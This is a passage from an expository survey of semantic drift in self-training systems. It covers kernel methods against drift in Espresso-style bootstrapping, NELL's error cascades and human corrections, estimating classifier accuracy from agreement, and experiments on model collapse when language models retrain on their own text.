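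### Discounting later rounds

Komachi and colleagues proposed replacing the loop with a method called the von Neumann kernel. It adds up the scores from all rounds but multiplies the weight of each successive round by a fixed factor, β:

K = A + βA^2 + β^2A^3 + ...

Multiplying K by the seed scores gives the final scores. Early rounds, which favour candidates closely connected to the seed, count for much more than late ones, which favour the principal eigenvector. In the Geneva example with β = 0.05, Geneva's score is 1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.0025 × 5 + …, which settles near 1.11. Bali settles near 1.18 and each celebrity near 0.07. Bali scores slightly higher than the seed because it fits two patterns, but the celebrities stay far behind however many rounds the sum includes.

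A loop can produce the same totals. Each round multiplies the current totals by A and by 0.05, then adds the scores that Geneva alone produced in the first round (1 for Geneva and 1 for Bali). Discounting therefore anchors the totals to the seeds, because the loop adds the seeds' contribution again in every round, while simplified Espresso adds it only once.

The anchor weakens as β increases. In this example β must stay below about 0.21, or the sum grows without limit. At β = 0.2, Geneva scores 3.3 while Bali and each celebrity score 8.3. Shimbo, Ito and colleagues showed in *On the properties of von Neumann kernels for link analysis* (2009) that the kernel measures direct relatedness when β is small and matches HITS as β nears its upper limit. Someone who uses the kernel has to choose β instead of a stopping round.

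The second method, the regularized Laplacian kernel, is less sensitive to that choice. In the tests, its results stayed stable over a wide range of β, whereas the von Neumann kernel's changed sharply. The Laplacian kernel also reduces the weight of candidates that share patterns with many others, which limits the effect of generic patterns.

The table gives recall, which here means the share of test passages that received the correct sense. The last column covers all the nouns in the data set.

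| Method | "Bank", most frequent sense | "Bank", other senses | All test nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most frequent sense | 100% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Simplified Espresso | 100% | 0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered Espresso, run to convergence | 100% | 30.2% | 46.9% |
| Filtered Espresso, stopped at the best round | 94.4% | 67.4% | 66.5% |
| Von Neumann kernel | 92.1% | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| Regularized Laplacian kernel | 92.1% | 62.8% | 67.1% |

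The kernels did about as well as the filtered version stopped at its best round, slightly worse on "bank" and slightly better across all nouns. Their advantage is that they don't require finding the best round. Without early stopping, filtering helped very little on nouns. It helped more in Komachi's later results for all the words in the data set. There, the filtered version reached 59.1% at convergence, compared with 42.8% for simplified Espresso and about 65% for the kernels.

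Across all nouns, simplified Espresso did ten points worse than always guessing the most frequent sense. Komachi and colleagues think this is because the scores use pointwise mutual information, so the principal eigenvector does not always correspond to the most frequent sense. The loop drifts toward the candidates most strongly linked to one another, which are not always the most common kind.

Discounting also cannot make up for ambiguous patterns directly connected to the seeds. Komachi later used a version of the Laplacian method to collect travel terms from Japanese search logs, starting from five seeds that included the airlines JAL and ANA. When the patterns were the other words in users' queries, precision declined further down the list. The most prominent wrong entries were pornographic queries, followed by queries about food, jobs and housing, all of which are common in search logs.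 When the patterns were instead the links that users clicked, with the same seeds and settings, precision did not decline in this way.

### Choosing seeds by hubness

If the loop always drifts toward the same candidates, researchers can identify them before it starts. In *HITS-based Seed Selection and Stop List Construction for Bootstrapping*, Kiso, Shimbo and colleagues (2011) rank all candidates by their HITS score, which they call hubness, and have a person check the top of the ranking. If those candidates belong to the target category, they become the seeds, so the loop drifts toward the right category. Otherwise, they go on a stop list of items the program may never accept, and a person chooses the seeds in the usual way.

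Kiso and colleagues tested the choice of seeds on the most frequent sense of nine nouns, using seven seeds and five rounds of Espresso, and compared the results with the average of 1,000 random seed sets. Mean average precision, which is higher when correct items appear nearer the top of the list, averaged 68.4% with random seeds and 74.2% with the chosen seeds. The largest gain was for "line" (from 44.5% to 72.2%). The score rose from 74.8% to 84.8% for "bank" but fell from 69.4% to 62.4% for "degree".

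The stop lists helped much less. For the second most frequent sense of each noun, they raised mean average precision from 23.2% to 24.3%, a difference smaller than the usual variation between seed sets. Hubness is thus most useful when the loop already favours the target category. A rare category needs the stop list or some other protection, such as McIntosh and Curran's drift score.

### Limits of the proof

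The proof applies to a linear loop on fixed data, in which every round multiplies the scores by the same matrix. Filtered Espresso is not linear, because it sets low scores to zero, so the evidence that it drifts is experimental. The proof also doesn't cover programs that build up a permanent list, and Komachi and colleagues left open whether their kernels would work for such programs. Nor does it cover a loop that restores the seeds' scores before every round.

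Neural networks fit these conditions less closely. Retraining a network changes how it responds to its inputs, so no single matrix describes every round. A language model that trains on its own text also produces new data each round, whereas the table M never changes. Such a model can lose rare content and could also lose the influence of its original examples, but the eigenvector argument does not prove that either must happen.

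## NELL, the program that taught itself to read from 2010

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, is a self-training program that Tom Mitchell's team at Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010. Its task was to read web pages continuously, collect facts from them, and use those facts to get better at reading. NELL had completed 1,064 rounds by July 2017, compared with 200 in the MEDLINE experiments on word lists.

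NELL's main protection against drift was coupling. The program trained many concepts together under constraints, such as "no city is an emotion", so that each concept limited the others' errors. Earlier word-list programs used one such constraint, mutual exclusion. NELL added several more and applied them to relations as well as categories.

### How NELL worked

The first version of NELL covered 123 categories, such as cities and record labels, and 55 relations, such as which sport a team plays. Each started with 10 to 15 seed examples (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010, *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*).

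All the facts went into a shared knowledge base, which kept candidates separate from beliefs. A candidate was a fact that some component of NELL had proposed. A belief was one that NELL had accepted and would train on. There were four components:

- The pattern learner looked for patterns such as "mayor of X" in two billion sentences from the web, and used them to find new members of a category.
- The list extractor searched the web for known members of a category, then took further items from the lists and tables on the pages it found.
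- The morphology classifier judged other components' candidates by their form. It learned, for example, that a phrase ending in "peak" is probably a mountain.
- The rule learner inferred new relations from existing ones. One of its rules gave a 95% probability that an athlete in the NBA plays basketball.

A program called the knowledge integrator then promoted a candidate to a belief if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with less confidence. In the next iteration, the components retrained on the enlarged set of beliefs.

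These probabilities were partly rules of thumb. If c patterns matched a candidate, the pattern learner gave it a probability of 1 − 0.5^c. Three patterns gave 0.875 and four gave about 0.94, so a candidate needed four patterns to become a belief without support from another component. The formula treats every pattern as wrong half the time, independently of the others, so a misleading pattern counted as much as a precise one.

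NELL used the constraints both in training and at promotion. During training, members of one category served as counterexamples for the categories that excluded it, which helped the components discard patterns and lists that were too general. At promotion, the integrator rejected any candidate that already belonged to an excluded category. It also checked the terms of each relation, so the two terms in "has offices in" had to be at least candidates for the categories organisation and location.

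People had little influence once the program was running. Every ten iterations, someone spent a few minutes reviewing the rule learner's proposals and approved 92% of them. One rejected rule would have listed New York as the location of every blog owned by the media industry. The roughly 2,000 seeds also soon made up a small part of the training data, because NELL promoted almost 10,000 beliefs in its first iteration alone.

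### The first 67 days

In 67 days, NELL completed 66 iterations and promoted 242,453 beliefs. To measure how precision changed, Carlson and colleagues divided the run into three periods and judged a random sample of 100 beliefs from each. They counted facts that had once been true, such as a team's former coach, as correct. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

| Iterations | Beliefs promoted | Precision in the sample | Margin of error (95%) | Estimated wrong beliefs |
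|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | ±6 points | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | ±9 points | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | ±10 points | 32,700 |

With samples this small, the drop from 71% to 57% is only just larger than chance could plausibly produce, but the fall over the whole run is far too large to be sampling error. Precision across all beliefs was about 74%.

NELL promoted beliefs at nearly the same rate in the second and third periods. Anyone who watched only the size of the knowledge base would have seen steady progress, but the number of correct beliefs added per period fell from about 80,000 to 43,000.

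Carlson and colleagues name two causes. NELL extracted the easiest facts first, so later iterations needed more accurate extractors to reach the same precision. Its mistakes also led it to make more mistakes.

The emotion category illustrates the first cause. NELL began with common words such as "gladness" and "loneliness", which appear in many sentences. Later, only rarer words such as "cavilingness" were left to add, and NELL also added some phrases that do not name emotions. A program with no feedback loop would face the same difficulty, because rare words offer less evidence.

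### How "persistent cookies" became a baked good

Carlson and colleagues traced one error of the second kind through the program:

1. The knowledge base listed "cookies" as a baked good, which is correct.
2. Web pages about browsers often mention that cookies "are enabled in" some program. Because "cookies" was a known baked good, the pattern learner accepted "X are enabled in" as a pattern for the category.
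3. The new pattern matched "persistent cookies", which are small files that a website leaves on a user's computer. The phrase became a candidate.
4. The morphology classifier had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" are usually baked goods, so it gave the candidate a high probability.
5. The integrator promoted "persistent cookies" to a belief.

Every component could then train on the new belief. A news article from that autumn about Carnegie Mellon University's NELL reports that after the system labelled "internet cookies" as baked goods, one mistake led to another in that category.

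As with "Iris" and "Rose", the trouble began with a correct entry that had two meanings. But unlike the early word-list programs, NELL had evidence from several components as a safeguard. If two components each make errors 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same item only 1% of the time. More than half of NELL's beliefs had support from more than one component.

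Here the two errors were not independent. One component examined the surrounding words and the other examined the phrase itself, but both had learned from the same ambiguous word. Their agreement therefore added much less information than the design assumed.

Mutual exclusion could help only if NELL already had "persistent cookies" in a category that excluded baked goods. Carlson and colleagues suggested asking a person about the pattern instead. "X are enabled in" would match very few baked goods, which is a warning sign, but such a pattern might also lead to a part of the category that NELL had missed. A person could judge the pattern in seconds, and rejecting it would block all the false members it might bring in.

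### Card games and record labels

Precision varied greatly between categories. Carlson and colleagues judged 25 beliefs per period for each of seven categories and seven relations, including these:

| Category or relation | Precision in the three periods | Beliefs promoted in the three periods |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | 40%, 20%, 0% | 584, 552, 2,472 |
| Record label | 100%, 100%, 100% | 1,384, 890, 748 |
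| City | 92%, 80%, 96% | 4,311, 3,362, 1,002 |
| Scientist | 96%, 100%, 100% | 768, 1, 404 |
| Team won trophy | 88%, 72%, 44% | 119, 104, 174 |

A sample of 25 with no errors is compatible with an error rate as high as about 11%, so NELL's list of record labels may have contained some errors. It was still clearly more accurate than the list of card games.

Carlson and colleagues attribute NELL's errors in the card game category to the large amount of casino spam on the web. NELL extracted strings of words such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list" and recorded them as card games. About 350 of the 584 entries from the first period were probably wrong, so in later periods the components trained on a category made up mostly of errors.

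The promotion counts help indicate which cause was at work. NELL could promote up to 250 members of a category per iteration but, unlike BASILISK, did not have to add a fixed number. If its thresholds had measured accuracy well, a shortage of easy facts would have led to fewer promotions at about the same precision. Record labels fit that pattern. For card games, promotions more than quadrupled in the last period while precision fell to zero, which suggests that the criterion had changed.

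Carlson and colleagues do not estimate how much each cause contributed to the overall decline. One way to measure this would have been to stop retraining the components after an early iteration but let them continue extracting facts. Any decline after that point would have come from harder cases alone.

### Beliefs that NELL could not withdraw

The 2010 version never demoted a belief, so a wrong belief stayed in the training data even if later evidence contradicted it. The constraints could also keep the correct fact out.

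*Learning to Refine an Automatically Extracted Knowledge Base using Markov Logic*, by Jiang, Lowd and Dou, gives the example of "Los Angeles county". NELL first found strong evidence that it was a city and promoted that claim. NELL later found even stronger evidence that it was a county, but the two categories were mutually exclusive, so the integrator rejected the correct answer. NELL always resolved such conflicts in favour of the claim that arrived first.

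The team's first response was to correct NELL by hand. According to the project's account from October 2010, quoted on the reference website History of Information, the knowledge base held about a third of a million facts after six months without human supervision, with an estimated precision of 71%. Precision was between 90% and 99% for three quarters of the categories and relations, and between 25% and 60% for many of the rest. The team could not yet explain why NELL improved at some kinds of reading and got worse at others.

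In June 2010 the researchers began reviewing the knowledge base every few weeks. They spent about five minutes on each category and relation and, where NELL was going wrong, labelled the most blatant errors. NELL then trained on these labels together with its own. In a spot test in July, average precision was about 87%.

The improvement from 71% to 87% may overstate the effect of the corrections. The 71% figure covers all the beliefs together, so large categories count for more. The 87% figure is an average "over all categories and relations", which may mean that each counted equally. If three quarters of the categories and relations had a precision of about 95% and the rest about 42%, an equally weighted average would have been around 82% before the corrections.

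### What the constraints contributed

In a companion paper, also from 2010, the team trained extractors with and without coupling and found the coupled ones significantly more accurate. Jiang and colleagues concluded from NELL's record that coupling slowed the decline in precision but did not prevent it.

Their own experiment tested how much the constraints help decide which facts to believe. They took the knowledge base from iteration 165, when NELL had extracted more than 943,000 candidates, and reassessed candidates from 10 categories and 13 relations, mostly about sport.

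Their method, a Markov logic network, assigns a probability to each possible combination of true and false facts. Combinations that break a constraint get a probability of zero, and the others are more probable if they include facts NELL was more confident in. The method can then classify "Los Angeles county" as a county if that fits the evidence better overall, regardless of which fact NELL found first.

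Jiang and colleagues tested three versions of the method, each with and without the constraints, on 4,511 facts that people had labelled. They measured how well each version ranked true facts above false ones, using the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is a perfect score. The constraints raised this score from 0.804 to 0.874 in the simplest version, from 0.817 to 0.881 in the second, and from 0.823 to 0.899 in the third. NELL's own ranking scored 0.765.

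The constraints made much less difference to the final decisions about which facts to accept. F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of true facts found, rose by at most 1.5 percentage points. Most versions also used human labels to decide how far to trust NELL's confidence scores, so the constraints do not account for all of the improvement over NELL. Because the method cleaned up facts NELL had already collected, the experiment does not show how much drift the constraints prevented during training.

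As with stop categories for word lists, the constraints depended on which categories the developers had thought to include. Years later, NELL's category of machine learning authors was still well under 50% correct. Many of the errors were computer scientists from other fields, such as Robert Kraut, who studies how people use computers. The developers thought a category for authors in his field would have helped.

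### Ambiguous gene names

This weakness appeared much faster in scientific text. *Bootstrapping Biomedical Ontologies for Scientific Text using NELL* (Movshovitz-Attias and Cohen, 2012) applied NELL's method to 200,000 biomedical articles, with categories and seeds taken automatically from existing scientific databases. One category was fruit fly genes, which have names such as "white", "arm" and "dad".

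These names are correct seeds but poor examples to learn from, because "white" appears mostly in sentences that have nothing to do with genes. The researchers would have needed categories for colours, body parts, family members and so on to exclude these other meanings by coupling. They considered a complete set infeasible in practice.

NELL's method drifted within five iterations when it started from 50 seeds drawn at random from a dictionary of fly genes. After seven iterations it had collected 130 terms, of which 93 were in the dictionary. After 50 iterations it had 651, of which 186 (29%) were correct. Only about 18% of the terms added after the seventh iteration were correct.

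Movshovitz-Attias and Cohen's remedy, BioNELL, separates the question of whether a term belongs to a category from the question of whether the program should learn from it. For each term, it calculates:

score = occurrences in web documents that mention the category / occurrences in all web documents

For "white" and "fly gene", the score is close to zero. After every iteration, BioNELL recalculates the scores and trains only on terms that score above 0.25. It keeps the other terms in the knowledge base as facts but does not use them to find new facts. The scores come from a fixed collection of 500 million web pages, so they provide a fixed reference that the learning loop cannot change.

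| Method | Terms collected | Correct terms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL, random seeds | 651 | 186 | 29% |
| BioNELL, same random seeds | 338 | 248 | 73% |
| BioNELL, 50 highest-scoring seeds | 132 | 109 | 83% |

Starting from the same randomly chosen seeds, BioNELL found more correct genes than NELL and far fewer wrong ones. Choosing better seeds raised precision further but reduced the number of correct genes it found. Some gene names are unambiguous but rare on the general web, so the score can exclude good examples.

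The method helped less with other categories. Precision rose from 15% to 66% for chemical compounds, but only from 40% to 52% for drugs and from 37% to 43% for diseases. The dictionaries for these categories were incomplete, so true precision was probably higher for both programs.

The version in this experiment had less protection than NELL itself. It had no relations, so it could not check the terms of relations or use a later NELL component that recognises when one word names two different things.

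### Corrections and accuracy up to 2017

By 2017, NELL could withdraw beliefs. Its components proposed deletions as well as additions, and the integrator revised its confidence in existing beliefs in each iteration. Most constraints had become soft, so breaking one lowered a belief's score but didn't rule it out. NELL had 293 categories, 461 relations and over a million constraints.

In July 2017 NELL's knowledge base contained about 117 million beliefs, of which 3.81 million, or about 3%, were high-confidence. A belief counted as high-confidence if one component gave it a probability of at least 0.9 or if several components had proposed it independently.

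To measure progress, the developers took the knowledge base from 12 iterations between the 166th and the 1,026th. They retrained NELL on each one and had it extract facts from web text. They examined its 1,000 most confident new predictions for each of 31 categories and relations, leaving out any item on which people had ever given feedback. They judged about 11,000 predictions by hand. Mean average precision rose over the period, which ended in November 2016.

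NELL's reading therefore improved after declining in its first months, at least for its highest-confidence predictions. The test did not cover NELL's many low-confidence beliefs.

Coupling alone does not explain NELL's performance, because people corrected it throughout. Over its first 802 iterations, they sent it 85,088 corrections, nearly all of them pointing out false beliefs, an average of 1,467 a month, or 2.4 for each category and relation. Project members supplied most of the corrections in the first two years, and visitors to NELL's website and its Twitter followers supplied most of the later ones.

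The largest burst of corrections came between iterations 100 and 177, and the earliest knowledge base tested came from iteration 166, so the test has no starting point from before the corrections. The developers had also added new components over the years, including ones that used live web searches, images and numerical representations of word meaning. A fair test of coupling would have needed a second copy of NELL that received the same corrections and components but had no constraints.

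The corrections were few compared with the errors. NELL made an estimated 64,000 false promotions in its first 67 days, when it was far smaller. Each correction could still have a wide effect, because NELL trained on it and could apply what it learned to similar phrases. Accuracy rose while the number of corrections declined, so the improvement did not depend on increasing amounts of human work.

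Some errors survived all of this. NELL's list of positions in sports teams contained many correct entries, such as "quarterback" and "first base", but it also included "defence layer" and "cloud layer" because NELL had learned, with high confidence, that phrases ending in "layer" named positions. The error may have come from the word "player", since the morphology classifier used word endings as evidence. Self-training spread the error, and NELL had no easy way to detect it.

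NELL was also poor at detecting when a category was complete. It found most of the world's countries within a few hundred iterations but kept searching long after it had stopped finding useful ones. Its search for new planets produced "counter earth" and "asteroid ida".

Users on the project's discussion forum, Google Groups' *NELL*, reported in February and March 2019 that its web server was unavailable.

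### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Checking 11,000 predictions by hand is slow, so NELL's developers looked for a way to estimate accuracy without labels. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell showed how to determine three classifiers' error rates from how often they agree, if their errors are independent and each is right more than half the time.

Suppose that two classifiers decide whether a phrase names a city, with error rates e1 and e2. They agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the rate of agreement is:

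a12 = (1 − e1)(1 − e2) + e1 × e2

Doubling both sides and subtracting one gives:

2a12 − 1 = (1 − 2e1)(1 − 2e2)

A third classifier provides two more equations of the same form, for a13 and a23. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include classifier 1, and dividing by the equation for the remaining pair, leaves only e1:

(1 − 2e1)^2 = (2a12 − 1)(2a13 − 1) / (2a23 − 1)

The right-hand side contains only agreement rates, which anyone can calculate without knowing the correct answers. Because each classifier is right more than half the time, 1 − 2e1 must be the positive square root.

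For example, if the true error rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, classifier 1 agrees with each of the others on 74% of phrases, and the other two agree with each other on 68%. The formula gives 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8. So 1 − 2e1 = 0.8 and e1 = 0.1, which matches the true rate.

The method fails if classifiers share their errors. Suppose all three have an error rate of 0.2, classifiers 1 and 2 always make the same mistakes, and classifier 3 errs independently of them. Classifiers 1 and 2 agree on every phrase, and each agrees with classifier 3 on 68% of phrases. For both classifiers 1 and 2, the formula gives 1 × 0.36 / 0.36 = 1, so their estimated error rates are zero. The estimate for classifier 3 is 0.32, although it is as accurate as the others and only its disagreement with them could have revealed their mistakes.

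NELL's classifiers tended to make errors on the same phrases. Platanios and colleagues tested four of them on 15 categories, with about 20,000 labelled phrases for each category. One classifier used the adjectives that occurred with a phrase, another used the verbs, a third used other surrounding words, and the fourth used the form of the phrase itself. On average, pairs of classifiers made errors together roughly nine times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

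When Platanios and colleagues applied the formula to three of these classifiers, its estimates were wrong by 2.8 percentage points on average, which is considerable for classifiers whose true error rates were often below 10%. Some estimates were impossible because they fell outside the range from 0% to 50%.

They therefore developed a second method that allows for shared errors. The unknowns are the error rate of each classifier and the rate at which each possible group errs together, which makes 15 for four classifiers. The rates of agreement supply only 11 equations, so many solutions fit the data, and the method chooses the one in which the errors are closest to independent. Its estimates of the individual classifiers' error rates were off by 0.5 points on average, and it ranked the four classifiers correctly in every category. With just 50 unlabelled phrases per category, the estimates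 were off by 0.8 points on average.

These results are impressive, but the second method would still fail in the example of the identical pair. Error rates of 0, 0 and 0.32 with fully independent errors produce the same pattern of agreement as the true rates of 0.2 with shared errors. The method selects the explanation in which errors are more independent, which here is the wrong one. It worked well on NELL's classifiers because their shared errors, though common, were less extreme.

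*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) presents a later version that also uses logical constraints between categories. If one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it an emotion, at least one of them must be wrong. These constraints can reveal some errors that agreement within a single category would hide, but they would not catch the "persistent cookies" error unless some classifier placed the phrase in a category that excludes baked goods.

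When its developers described it in 2018, NELL did not yet use any of these estimates to direct its own learning. It could not identify the categories where it was doing badly and concentrate on those.

### Consistency and correctness

Agreement rates also cannot show whether the classifiers are right more than half the time. Three classifiers with error rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 agree exactly as often as three with error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Someone has to supply the information that distinguishes the two cases, for example by labelling a small sample.

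NELL's developers saw this as part of a more general problem. A program that learns on its own can check whether its beliefs are consistent with one another and with what it reads, but not whether they are correct. If a fact inferred from a learned rule matches a fact extracted from a web page, both may be right, or the rule and the extractor may share an error. The same ambiguity arises when a language model treats its own most common answer as correct.

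NELL's training nevertheless aimed at consistency, because that was what the program could measure. Its developers asked when a learner that becomes more consistent is guaranteed to become more correct. The work on agreement gives a partial answer for classifiers that make independent errors and are more accurate than chance. The developers left the question open for systems like NELL, whose components pick up one another's mistakes.

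## Language models retrained on text they wrote

NELL trained only on facts that passed a threshold. A language model can train on whatever it writes, with little or no selection. Researchers call the resulting damage "model collapse". Each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output and gradually loses information about the original data, usually starting with rare content.

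### How rare content disappears

Suppose 1% of a large collection of text is about a rare topic, and a model learns from a random sample of 100 passages. The chance that none of them is about that topic is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, a model that learns the share of each topic in its sample would never write about this one. The next model, trained on 100 passages written by the first, could not learn about it either.

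If the topic survives the first round, it faces a similar risk in the next. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and over 80% after ten. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that without new data, only one kind of content eventually remains in such a loop. Each kind's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so the rare topic has a 1% chance of replacing all the others. This happens by chance alone, without any misleading pattern or ambiguous word.

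Larger samples slow the process. A sample of 1,000 passages has only about a 0.004% chance of missing a topic that appears in 1% of passages, but about a 90% chance of missing one that appears in 1 in 10,000.

Real models differ from this example in several ways. A neural network gives every word some probability, so a rare topic's share seldom falls to exactly zero, and a suitable prompt may still get the model to write about it. Most experiments also start from a model already trained on a lot of human text.

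The loss also gets worse when a network cannot represent its data exactly or when its training method favours some patterns over others. Common settings for generating text add to the loss by excluding the least likely words at each step. *ForTIFAI* (2025) notes that generated text would over-represent common content even if the model matched its data perfectly.

### The 2024 experiments

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a paper in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) in the collection, the model then generated the next 64. They trained the next generation of the model on this text.

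The researchers measured the damage by perplexity on real text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well. Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34, meaning the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 34 tokens at each step. Over the next nine generations, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when the models trained on none of the original text. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the damage was minor.

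In one example, the prompt was about the builders of medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a confused passage about church architecture, and the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

As expected from the sampling example, a growing share of the output was text to which the original model assigned high probability. But later generations also produced passages that the original model would almost never have generated, so repeated retraining was introducing new errors as well as removing rare content.

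How the model generated text probably contributed to the loss. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing words at random. This favours common content in every round.

The rapid collapse described in some other reports may have a technical cause. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained StableLM-2-1.6B on its own text for three generations. When their software used the same random numbers for every prompt and in every generation, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15. The model kept sampling the words that those numbers happened to favour, and training made those words more probable still. With separate random numbers for each prompt, the share stayed above 0.99.

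This flaw cannot explain the *Nature* result, because beam search does not draw random numbers. But Liu and Han found the same flaw in another published experiment, where three quarters of the texts generated in one round were copies that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Even with the flaw fixed, five of the eight models they tested drifted slowly and three became incoherent. The incoherent models still scored well on diversity because their nonsense was different each time.

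### Keeping the human data

In the harsher of the two *Nature* experiments, each generation's text replaced the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with keeping the original data and adding each generation's text to it (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024). They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Error on test stories rose with each generation when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they added to it.

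Accumulation also gives later models more training data. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers trained models on purely synthetic datasets of the same growing size. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so keeping the original data mattered. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment tests the value of a fixed original source, which need not be human.

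In a simple linear model, keeping old data limits the total error. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, new data make up a smaller share of the whole each round, and round i adds at most 1/i² as much error as the first. The total therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first round's error. If each round instead uses a larger but purely synthetic collection, round i adds 1/i as much error as the first, and the total again grows without limit.

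Keeping the original data prevents the topics in it from disappearing from the training set. In the sampling example, suppose that one of the first 100 passages is about the rare topic. After nine more rounds of 100 generated passages each, the topic still makes up at least 0.1% of the data. If the first 100 passages missed the topic, however, keeping them does not help, and the model needs new human data that covers it.

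Rare content can also disappear even when the error is limited. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can leave a worse final model than training on real data alone.

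### How much human data is enough

Recent theoretical results differ because they rest on different assumptions. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a program that estimates the mean and spread of a bell curve. The program keeps all its data, and it cannot tell the real items in each new batch from the synthetic ones. Even if every later batch is entirely synthetic, the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its initial value.

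If a fixed share of every batch is real, however small, the estimates eventually converge on the truth. The exact condition is that the following sum must grow without limit:

sum over all rounds of (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all the data)

With batches of equal size, the second factor shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. A constant real share therefore works, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit. The real share can also shrink towards zero if it does so slowly, but shrinking as fast as 1/t makes it too small.

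Convergence can take a very long time. Learning is about as fast as with purely real data if less than half of each batch is synthetic, but it slows down if more than half is. Turgeman and Tirer's equations imply that halving the squared error takes about 32 times as many rounds with 90% synthetic data, compared with twice as many when most of the data are real.

*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that gradually shrinking the share of real data always fails in the long run. This seems to contradict Turgeman and Tirer's conclusion, but the two probably differ because Turgeman and Tirer's program keeps all its earlier data, whereas this result concerns real data mixed into each new generation.

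*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier guarantees underestimated how much human data a model needs. Those guarantees compared probability distributions using ordinary geometric distance, which becomes misleading when there are many possible outcomes. Suppose two distributions over 10,000 words are each spread evenly over a different half of the vocabulary. They have no words in common, but the distance between them is only 0.02. With a better measure, the amount of human data needed for a guarantee grows much faster with the number of outcomes. A model might need less than this, because the guarantee only gives an amount that is certain to be enough.

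Human data can also help indirectly. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. A model can train entirely on another model's text without collapsing if that model learns only from stable sources.

### What "collapse" means

Part of the disagreement about model collapse is over what the term means. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some require error to grow without limit, while others count any increase in error compared with training on real data. Still others refer to a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare content, or the appearance of content that the real data would never contain.

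The same result can count as collapse under one of these definitions and not under another. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The paper reporting the experiment called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped increasing.

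Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic decline is unlikely for leading models, because developers do not delete their human data after each round. They expect some rare content to disappear but do not know how much or how quickly. For concept drift, this milder collapse matters more than the catastrophic kind, because a model can lose rare content while its average error barely changes.

Average scores can also miss a loss of factual knowledge. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly retrained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on mixtures of real and synthetic text. They describe a stage in which the model still answers confidently and in the right format but gets more facts wrong. One question asked what two groups in ancient India had jointly opposed. When half the training text was synthetic, the second generation of the model gave the correct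 answer, "Brahminic orthodoxy", with a probability of 0.95, and the eleventh gave a wrong one, "Legalistic asceticism", with a probability of 0.98. This is a single example, and the original model had also answered the question wrongly, but it shows that confidence can stay high when a correct answer changes to a wrong one.

### The OLMo-2 experiment

Most experiments that found collapse used small models and unselective generation, while most reports of self-improvement came from larger models with carefully designed training data. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* tried to separate these factors by using unselective generation with larger models, the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of OLMo-2. OLMo-2's original training data is public, so the researchers could measure how well each successive model still predicted that text.

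In each of three rounds, the current model wrote one billion tokens and trained on them, with no human text added. It started each passage from zero, three or 64 tokens of the original data. The task score below is an average over six tests of knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

| Model | Starting text | Task score before | Task score after three rounds | Perplexity before | Perplexity after three rounds |
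|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 59.9 | 58.6 | 11.04 | 11.84 |
| 7B | 3 tokens | 59.9 | 58.4 | 11.04 | 11.99 |
| 7B | 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.0 | 11.04 | 12.01 |
| 13B | None | 65.3 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.24 |
| 13B | 3 tokens | 65.3 | 63.1 | 9.61 | 10.07 |
| 13B | 64 tokens | 65.3 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.12 |

The average task score fell in every round under all six conditions, though the declines are small and the study gives no margins of error. Perplexity rose in every round except the first for the 13B model with no starting text, when it fell to 9.32.

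The researchers also tested filtering on the 7B model for one round. The model wrote three billion tokens, and they kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, as measured by the model itself. The task scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, compared with 59.5 without filtering and 59.9 before training. Keeping the low-perplexity text thus recovered most of the small loss in task performance, keeping the middle third recovered all of it, and keeping the high-perplexity text recovered none. All three filters left perplexity on the original data slightly worse than without filtering.

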